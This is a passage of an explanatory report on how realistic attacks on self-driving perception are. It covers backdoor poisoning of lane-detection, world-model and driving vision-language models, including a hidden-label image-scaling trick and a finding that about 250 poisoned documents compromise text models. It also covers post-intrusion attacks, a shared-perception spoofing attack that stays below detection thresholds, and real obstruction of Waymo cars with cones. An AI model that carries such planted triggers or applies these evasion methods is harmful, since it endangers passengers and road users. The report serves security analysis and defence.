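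Attacks through the scene need only a place in the camera's view, while corrupted commands need access to the car's text or voice input. Readable signs require knowing the model's prompt and having a way to query it, while JackZebra's main test required the network's weights. The equipment ranges from a printer to a second car with a screen and cameras. A sign can affect every susceptible car that passes, but JackZebra can lead only one car at a time. In the strongest demonstration, JackZebra diverted simulated cars to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The physical tests used only small robot and model cars.

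## How realistic are attacks from inside the vehicle, its data or its network?

Attacks through training data or vehicle software can reach far more cars than a roadside attack, but few people have the access these attacks require. How realistic they are depends on how much data or software an attacker must control and how likely an outsider is to gain access.

### Teaching a network a hidden exception

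To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples to the training data that pair a trigger with a wrong answer. Training then tries to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ L(f(x), y) over D + Σ L(f(x + t), y*) over Δ

Here D is the clean data, with images x and correct labels y. The attacker's additions Δ contain the trigger t and the wrong label y*, f is the network, and L measures its error. Both parts can be small if the network learns the normal task plus one exception. A developer's test images don't contain the trigger, so testing with them measures only the first part.

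Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one lying down, at a particular position beside the lane. They could not find this arrangement in common driving datasets, so it was unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident. They assumed an attacker who works for an outside company that supplies or labels images and doesn't know what kind of network the customer will train.

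When 20 of the 3,626 training images (0.6%) were poisoned, the cones turned the predicted driving direction by 16 to 25 degrees, depending on the network, compared with 1 to 3 degrees in clean networks. Poisoning 100 images (2.8%) raised the average across four networks only from 21.5 to 23.9 degrees. Without the cones, the poisoned networks were about as accurate as clean ones. The angles come from points in the camera image, so they are not steering angles.

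An inspector might notice a wrong label, so Han and colleagues also made poisoned images whose labels look right. Software usually shrinks images before training, and a carefully altered image can look normal at full size but turn into a different picture when shrunk. The attacker looks for the image s that minimises

‖s − s₀‖ + ‖shrink(s) − s₁‖

where s₀ is a normal picture of a road bending right and s₁ is a small picture of a road bending left, with the cones in it. The label "bends right" is correct for the image the inspector checks but wrong for the one the network learns from. The attacker has to know the shrinking method, but 20 of the 21 public lane-detection programs that the group examined used one of two common methods. A developer could catch the trick by inspecting the shrunken images.

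The group then tested real cones on real roads with a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a ground robot. The robot's network interpreted a right turn as a left turn, and the robot drove into roadside trees. The attack thus succeeded at the system level with a physical trigger, but the group presents examples, not a success rate.

A later lane-detection attack, DBALD, succeeded 57% of the time with physical triggers. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training images, using an image generator to add mud or a cone where the network was most sensitive. The attacker needs access to the training set and knowledge of the network. The physical test used 100 photographs with real cones, taken by day and night at four closed-road sites. The success rate for digitally altered images was 74%.

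The backdoor was hard to remove. Retraining on clean data lowered the attack's digital success rate only from 74% to 64%. Deleting 400 of the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer lowered it to 16%, but normal accuracy also fell from 74% to 21%, which would make the network useless. Liao and colleagues also used a vision-language model to look for anything odd in the poisoned images, and it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

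### Backdoors in newer driving models

Some newer driving systems use a world model, a network that predicts the next few video frames from the last few. A second network then plans a path based on that prediction. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks the world model by pasting an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the four training frames it receives as input. The four frames it has to predict remain genuine, unaltered recordings, so the model learns that this rider always vanishes. The attacker never touches the second network's training data.

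An attack counted as successful if the rider was missing from all four predicted frames and the planned path continued forward when the car should have slowed down. This happened in 70% of tests with 2.5% of the training clips poisoned and in 86% with 5% poisoned, compared with 12.5% for a clean model. The poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on the usual measures of video quality and path accuracy, so those measures would not have exposed the backdoor.

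The exception was not very precise, though. A rider in blue set off the same failure in 25% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31%, so a developer who tested the model on oncoming cyclists might notice that something was wrong. Shuai and colleagues ran one open-source system on recorded scenes, so they did not test whether a car would hit the rider.

Some backdoor triggers are hard to produce on a road. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, planted a backdoor in DriveVLM, a driving model that answers questions about camera images. It worked about 90% of the time, with 2.5% to 10% of the data poisoned. The trigger combines graffiti on a wall with a prompt in a different language, such as Chinese instead of English, but a passer-by who paints the wall can't choose the language of the car's prompt. Another attack, in *Temporal Logic-Based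 Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), uses the movements of nearby vehicles as the trigger. This leaves nothing suspicious at the roadside, but the attacker needs several drivers to follow set paths around the target.

### A share of the data or a fixed number of images?

Most of these attacks poisoned a smaller share of the data than the 10% to 30% typical of the papers Grosse's group reviewed. But an attacker who poisons too little may still fail. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for general vision-language models, image triggers that worked poorly with 1% of the data poisoned became reliable at about 5%.

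However, the percentage of poisoned data may be the wrong measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise text models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

If an attacker needs to alter 1% of a manufacturer's training images, and the manufacturer has 10 million, the attacker must alter 100,000, which would take an organised effort or control of a supplier's systems. If a few hundred are enough regardless of the dataset's size, a single dishonest labeller could do it. Han's results are weak evidence that a small number is enough, since going from 20 to 100 images made little difference, but they come from one small dataset. Until someone repeats the test on driving datasets of different sizes, a manufacturer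 can't safely treat a large dataset as protection.

### What does fooling the network add after a break-in?

An attacker who has broken into a car's computers can change the camera images before they reach the neural network, or change the network's output. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) compares these options on small research robots that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network finds the point on the road to aim for, and a simple controller converts it into steering. The attacker knows the network completely and controls the data passing between the robot's components.

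Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack, with ten runs per attack. The table shows how far the steering value moved from its normal average, on the robot's own scale, and what the attack did to the computer.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Extra processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Overwrite the network's output | 0.72 | 2% | 0.3% |
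| Replace the camera image with a synthetic one | 0.34 | 9% | 1% |
| Adversarial example, one step | 0.27 | 24% | 21% |
| Adversarial example, ten steps | 0.42 | 3,360% | 69% |
| Discard camera frames | 0.08 | 25% | 75% |
| Project false lane lines onto the track | 0.27 | none | none |

Overwriting the output had the largest average effect and added almost no processing time. The ten-step adversarial example took about 35 times the normal processing time, so it also overloaded the robot's computer, which a monitoring program could easily detect. The ranking is uncertain because the results for overwriting varied so much that its true average effect could be smaller than the ten-step attack's. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the attacks have different aims and are not directly comparable.

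The projector attack deserves attention because it does not require breaking into the vehicle's systems. It moved the steering about as far as the one-step adversarial example, which required full knowledge of the neural network and control of its input.

An attacker who can already send steering commands gains almost nothing by computing adversarial examples. This follows from Breier and Hou's rule that an attack adds no risk if another attack is equally damaging and no harder. Direct commands also bypass checks on the network's output, such as TCP's navigation rule.

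Fooling the perception network still makes sense if the attacker can reach the camera data but not the steering. A manufacturer might put the two on separate vehicle networks, or have the steering computer reject commands without a valid digital signature. A false image gets past the signature check because the car's own software issues the resulting command, so better protection of steering commands gives an intruder more reason to attack perception. The attack may also be harder to trace, since the recorded command matches the perception network's output. Nguyen and colleagues recommend authenticating commands and limiting how fast the steering can change, but they did not test either defence.

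These robots each had one camera, no sensor fusion and no special security. The experiment therefore helps compare what an intruder could do after gaining access, but it doesn't show how easily someone could break into a production car's systems.

### When cars share what they detect

In collaborative perception, vehicles send each other sensor information by radio, so a car can detect a pedestrian hidden from its own sensors. They can share raw data, the features their neural networks extract, or lists of detected objects. As with the illusion attack, checking signatures does not expose a dishonest participant.

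If cars share only lists of detected objects, the attacker can send a box in the wrong place. Shared features are harder to falsify because the receiving car merges them with features from honest vehicles. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) developed PosePert, an attack on shared features. It slightly shifts the perceived position of a real car rather than inventing or erasing one.

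PosePert calculates the features that the car would produce in the false position, amplifies them and corrects them with a small network. A simplified calculation shows why it amplifies them. Suppose the receiver averages the positions reported by one attacker and n honest vehicles, and the attacker's report counts β times as much as an honest one. The car then appears to move by

β / (β + n)

of the distance the attacker wants. Against two honest vehicles, an unamplified report moves it by a third of that distance, and one with double weight moves it by half.

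Small shifts in a car's apparent position are hard to detect. One existing defence, CAD, looks for areas where the combined result conflicts with what a single vehicle's sensors measured, and its threshold is about 2.7 square metres. Shifting a 4-metre car half a metre sideways makes it cover only about 2 square metres of road that should be empty, which is below that threshold. An attacker who repeats such shifts over several frames can still create a false lane change, much as the patterned bodywork designed by Ju's group does.

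To test this, the researchers limited the shift to 0.5 metres per frame over three frames. They counted a result as dangerous if the victim's software predicted that the other car would come within 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking. The attacker always knew the shared perception model. The table shows how the results changed with the attacker's knowledge of the victim's prediction software.

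| Attacker's knowledge of the prediction software | Dangerous cases, simulated drives | Dangerous cases, real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 25–46% | 11% |
| Can only query it | 19–28% | 7% |
| None, uses a different predictor as a surrogate | 38–50% | 9% |

The ranges cover three perception models. The attacker did best on simulated drives without knowing the predictor. Zhang and colleagues explain that the victim used different prediction software in those tests, which exaggerates small tracking errors, so the result is not evidence that not knowing the predictor helps the attacker. The rates on real recordings were much lower, at three to five cases out of about 45, and are probably a better guide to how the attack would perform on the road.

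White-box knowledge of the perception model is more plausible here than at the roadside. Cars that share features usually run the same model, so the attacker's own car contains a copy, although extracting it may take considerable skill.

The researchers also ran the attack in a closed-loop simulator. When they shifted a car in the next lane towards the victim, the victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 tests and lost half its speed within a second on average. When they shifted a stopped car out of the victim's lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 tests. In the worst of these, the victim was a tenth of a second from a collision and could no longer stop.

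Existing defences detected at most 13% of the attacks on the driving scenarios. The group's own defence, PoseGuard, compares the vehicles' features only around objects that could affect the car's path, so that averaging over the whole scene does not hide a small local change. It caught 58% to 84% of attacks on simulated drives and 49% to 53% on real recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a car checking a single object ten times a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds, so PoseGuard first filters out objects on which the shared data and the car's own sensors agree.

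An attacker who knows about PoseGuard can also stop amplifying the features. In tests on single frames, the unamplified attack still moved the car close to the chosen position in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of these attacks. A simpler protection would be to rely on the car's own sensors wherever they have a good view, but this is hard to do without losing the detections of hidden objects that make sharing useful.

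There is little evidence that cars on the road share perception in this way. Zhang and colleagues cite a radio standard for communication between vehicles, a 2022 standard for sharing sensor data, and investment by companies such as Huawei, Bosch and Qualcomm. These are signs of preparation, but they don't show how many cars share perception now, and the group tested only academic software. Although the attack uses a network, the attacker's vehicle must also be within about 40 metres of the object the attacker wants to move.

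### How often does anyone find wider access?

Most of the 107 reports in the BSI's review concerned weaknesses that require physical access or proximity. In 18 of the reports, about one in six, an attacker could reach the weakness over the internet, according to heise online. The BSI could classify the origin of 59 reports, 46 of which came from security analysis or research. It considers criminal exploitation rather rare.

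A flaw that attackers can only exploit from nearby can still affect many cars. Researchers combined twelve flaws in a Czech manufacturer's infotainment systems to install malicious software over Bluetooth, and an estimated 1.4 million vehicles had the affected systems. In a Japanese manufacturer's system, an initial intrusion over Bluetooth gave permanent access through the mobile network. According to heise online, attackers could also have controlled functions such as steering, which would have left them little reason to fool a neural network.

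Weaknesses in manufacturers' servers matter more for poisoning. A configuration error left position data from about 800,000 Volkswagen group electric vehicles open to anyone on the internet, and a flaw in another manufacturer's web portal would have let an outsider unlock and start other people's cars. Neither case involved training data, and poisoning requires changing data, not just reading it. Still, the cases weaken the assumption that outsiders can't reach a manufacturer's systems. The BSI also recorded an increase in vulnerabilities in manufacturers' software and external applications.

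The review counts what people reported, so it can't show how many weaknesses exist or how many attackers keep them secret. Its figures end in March 2025. The BSI names manipulated inputs to AI components and sensors as a new risk, but none of the cases heise online describes involved a poisoned or misled perception network.

Attacks from inside require access to the training data, the vehicle's computers or another vehicle that shares perception data with it. Poisoning the training data can work without knowledge of the neural network, while PosePert, an attack on shared perception, needs the shared perception model. The equipment can be as simple as a computer and two traffic cones. One poisoned model could reach a whole fleet, but each use also needs a trigger on the road. PosePert affects only nearby vehicles. In the strongest demonstration, a backdoor made a ground robot turn the wrong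 way and hit roadside trees.

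## What have people actually done to automated vehicles on public roads?

Researchers have made cars misread signs, brake for projected images of pedestrians and fail to detect real ones. People who wanted to disrupt automated vehicles have used much simpler means, such as traffic cones, eggs, fire and their own cars.

### Eggs and cones in Denver

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police there believe one man has since egged its cars at least 30 times. He pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, puts traffic cones around it and throws eggs, sometimes without leaving his seat. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that seven of the eggings took place in October. Neither article reports how many involved cones.

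Police have photos and video of the man, and they traced the Toyota to a company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers. But the district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because he had caused no damage. The office was also collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to stop him. Waymo says it had to take the cars out of service and clean them. Tangermann puts the total cost at roughly $2,000, or less than $70 per egging.

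Parking a Toyota across the lane would score about 1 point on the five factors in ISO/SAE 21434, for the small effort of finding a Waymo on the street. Printing a finished sign pattern has the same illustrative score, but the pattern has to fool the particular car, while the parked Toyota would block any car.

### The car is right about the cone

Tangermann, a journalist, explains that Waymo's cars treat cones as marking areas they must not enter. Waymo did not provide this explanation, but it fits what happened. If it is correct, the car correctly detects the cone and its planner follows a sensible rule, since a cone in the road usually protects a hole or a worker. The man exploits the car's caution, much as *Too Afraid to Drive* does with cardboard boxes. Retraining the detector would not help, and a second type of sensor would only confirm that the cone is there.

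Denver is poor evidence about cones on their own, because the Toyota would have stopped the cars anyway. The San Francisco protests of July 2023 are a better test. Activists from Safe Street Rebel, a group that opposed the expansion of driverless taxis, put single cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, and the cars stayed where they were until someone took the cones off. Tangermann describes such cones as obstructing the cameras, which would make them more like tape over a lens than an obstacle in the road. Stopping is a reasonable response to a blocked view, and doesn't show that the car was deceived.

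A harmless object such as a cone can strand a driverless car until a passenger, a passer-by or the company's staff removes it, whereas a human driver would get out and move it.

Waymo could make its cars more willing to drive past cones, but software that ignores a prankster's cone more readily might also ignore one that protects a road crew. Even without that change, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In another incident, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Having remote staff look at the scene and decide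 is safer but slower.

Most other recorded interference is vandalism. People have set Waymo cars on fire, smashed them, slashed their tyres, covered them in graffiti and rammed one during a street takeover. None of this involves perception, but it shows that some people are willing to attack these cars and choose methods that need no technical knowledge.

### A hand signal that anyone can give

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, and is directly relevant to whether strangers could command a driverless car.

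Waymo recalled 4,488 automated cars in the US because they may not obey a traffic officer's gesture to stop, according to Jiemian's summary of a notice from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator (*Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车*, 2026). The fault affects cars running software older than the 17 September update. They may stop correctly for an officer's gesture but then enter the junction without permission. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

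The fault therefore seems to lie in how long the car stores the gesture rather than in whether it recognises it. An officer's signal is harder to store than a stop sign because it can change at any moment. A car that discards the signal too soon can drive into cross traffic when a passing van hides the officer, but one that keeps it too long will block the junction after the officer has left.

The recall shows that hand gestures influence what these cars do, but not that the cars obey just anyone. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what would happen if the person waving a car through a red light were not a police officer, and there is no public answer. The car could look for a uniform, but that is also a visual cue, and an impostor can buy one. Unlike a radio message, neither a hand gesture nor the readable signs that changed GPT-4o's driving commands can carry a digital signature.

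A false "stop" gesture wastes time, but a false "go" could cause a crash. A cautiously designed car would stop for almost anyone who signals it to, but would respond to a "go" signal only if its own sensors found the junction clear. Strangers could still strand the car, but they can already do that by standing in front of it.

### No confirmed attack on perception in traffic

There is no known confirmed case of anyone attacking a stranger's vehicle in traffic with a computed adversarial pattern or with false signals to its camera, LiDAR or radar. Neither the review by Fernández Llorca and colleagues nor heise online's account of the BSI's review describes one. The known successes on production cars, such as McAfee's tape and the projected pedestrian, were researchers' demonstrations.

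People in other industries have reported attacks on machine learning. In 2022, two years before their survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues published a smaller one, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Some reported evasion or poisoning, although ordinary security problems, such as stolen access and hijacked computers, seemed to worry them more. Many of those who considered an attack irrelevant said the way they used their system made it infeasible.

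This survey is useful mainly as history. The two largest groups of participants worked in healthcare (12.9%) and IT security (10.8%), and the results include nothing specific to driving. Only 28.7% of participants said they knew about attacks on machine learning, and participants tended to confuse attacks with ordinary failures, so some of the reported incidents may not have been attacks. But the anonymous survey turned up incidents that the media had not covered, so carmakers and robotaxi companies could have similar undisclosed incidents.

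### Why not just remove the sign?

One explanation for the lack of attacks is that saboteurs have easier options, as Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it down or cover it instead of designing a pattern that looks harmless but fools a network. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over.

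The Denver case supports this argument because the man wanted to stop robotaxis and did so without a computer. Breier and Hou discount an attack when an easier one does the same damage. Their rule leads to the same conclusion, since few ways of stranding a driverless car are easier than using a traffic cone.

The argument is weaker for attackers with other aims. Removing a sign endangers everyone at the junction, including human drivers, whereas a pattern can leave the sign readable to people and hide it only from certain cars. This would suit someone who wants to discredit one company, or to injure a passenger in a particular robotaxi without causing a pile-up first. Breier and Hou's rule doesn't apply here because the two attacks do different damage. The cone also affects only automated cars, since people simply move it, but it can only make a car stop and can't make it drive on when it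 should have stopped.

An attacker may also want to avoid suspicion. A missing stop sign is obvious, and a road crew will replace it, but a short strip of tape on a speed limit sign looks like wear, and an infrared lamp leaves nothing behind. Deniability would matter a great deal to someone who intended to cause a crash. It matters less when the consequences are mild, as in Denver, where the man carried on although the police had him on video.

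The ability to target one kind of car is a less convincing reason to choose a technical attack. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise, so a person at the roadside can pick one out by sight. A computed pattern has an advantage only if the attacker wants to affect one kind of car after leaving the scene. Even then, the pattern may fail on the intended cars or affect others.

The case for a printed adversarial pattern is somewhat stronger for repeated attacks. Someone has to place a cone each time, whereas a print keeps working once it is up. But removing a stop sign also has a lasting effect, and the cone tactic has spread from San Francisco to Denver without a file to copy. The print's advantage is that it can work repeatedly without drawing attention, since a junction where one model of car occasionally misses the stop sign could go unnoticed for weeks.

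All of this depends on having a pattern that works. Most patterns failed in the test of four production cars, and being discreet doesn't help a saboteur whose pattern fails. The argument that saboteurs will choose easier methods therefore explains current behavior well, since most people who dislike robotaxis only want to obstruct them. It is less reassuring about a patient attacker who has a particular victim in mind.

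### Would a human driver do better under attack?

Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) asked in *Crash Course* whether automated vehicles can still outperform human drivers when under attack. The paper is a work-in-progress argument and reports no experiment. They listed 14 published evasion attacks and checked whether each needed the network's parameters, its outputs, direct control of its input or an object in the scene. They then assumed a more realistic attacker, with little access to the model or its training data and no control over the weather, and compared human and automated drivers on four criteria.

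Marchiori and colleagues conclude that attacks become more feasible as the level of automation rises, because more of the driving depends on software. Causing a specific error remains difficult for an outsider, but disrupting the vehicle gets easier. The incidents in Denver and San Francisco fit this conclusion well. Marchiori and colleagues also note that simple changes to an input, made without any knowledge of the network, often work better than transfer attacks, which further supports Gilmer's argument.

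They expect a car to detect many realistic attacks and then hand over to a driver or otherwise protect itself. At level 3, the handover adds risk.

They are more optimistic about recovery and adaptability. They argue that highly automated vehicles should recover from an attack faster than less automated ones, because these vehicles have to operate without a driver, and that they could learn from attacks through retraining. Such vehicles ought to do this, but the evidence from the road is not encouraging. A Waymo surrounded by cones doesn't recover until someone helps it, whereas a person deals with the cones in seconds. Fleet learning could still be an advantage over time, because Waymo can update every car once it has fixed a weakness, while each human driver has to learn separately.

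Marchiori and colleagues also leave out poisoning because, they argue, car companies will have to produce and check their own training data. That assumption is also optimistic, since many developers adapt models that someone else has trained. Their conclusion that level 4 vehicles offer a safety benefit depends on attackers having no access to the model or the dataset.

Nobody has directly compared how tampering with a road affects human drivers and automated cars. A study would need to have both drive the same tampered road and count the crashes, unnecessary stops and delays for each. The result would probably depend on the attack. A missing sign might fool both, a computed pattern mainly the car, and a cone on the bonnet only the car.

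### How much does the silence prove?

Until recently there were few driverless cars to attack. NHTSA's recall letters to Waymo give a rough idea of the growth, although a recall need not cover every car. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), from February, covers 444 vehicles, and a second letter with the same title, from June, covers 672. *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), from May, covers 1,212, and a letter from June 2026 covers 3,871 (NHTSA, 2026). The November recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, ten times as many as the first letter did less than three years earlier.

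Distance driven allows a rough calculation. Suppose attacks happen at random, at a constant rate per mile, and that anyone recognises and reports a share *q* of them. If there are no reports after *M* miles, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / (q · M)

Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf. If every attack became public, the absence of known attacks would limit the rate to one per 90 million miles, or about one every five months at the current pace. If only one attack in ten became public, there could be one about every two weeks, and if only one in a hundred did, there could be four a week.

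The lack of reported attacks is good evidence against frequent, obvious attacks but poor evidence against rare or subtle ones. The formula also assumes that attacks happen at a steady rate, which isn't how human attackers behave. The rate could rise suddenly if someone published a pattern that worked reliably on a large fleet.

The share *q* may well be low, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that could drive at speed in freeway construction zones, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing. Neither recall involved a known attacker, but a witness would describe much the same thing if someone had hidden a barrier or a stop arm from a car's sensors. Misbehavior that continues after a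 fix isn't a useful clue to an attack either, since Claims Journal reports that most of the school bus violations NHTSA is investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix.

An attack that only makes a car brake is even less likely to leave a public record. Passengers may blame the braking on overcautious software, and without a collision there may be no official report. The company could examine its recordings, but it would first have to suspect an attack, and it has little reason to publish what it finds.

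The lack of reports is stronger evidence that no one has used printed patterns than that no one has used signals such as lasers. Someone may eventually find a sticker left in place, but an attacker can take a laser away after using it.

Operators could learn more by looking at where faults occur. A software fault tends to appear wherever the same conditions arise, while an altered sign affects cars at one spot, from the day someone alters it. A cluster of errors at a single junction could also have an innocent cause, such as low sun or a new advertisement, but the operator would know where to send someone to look.
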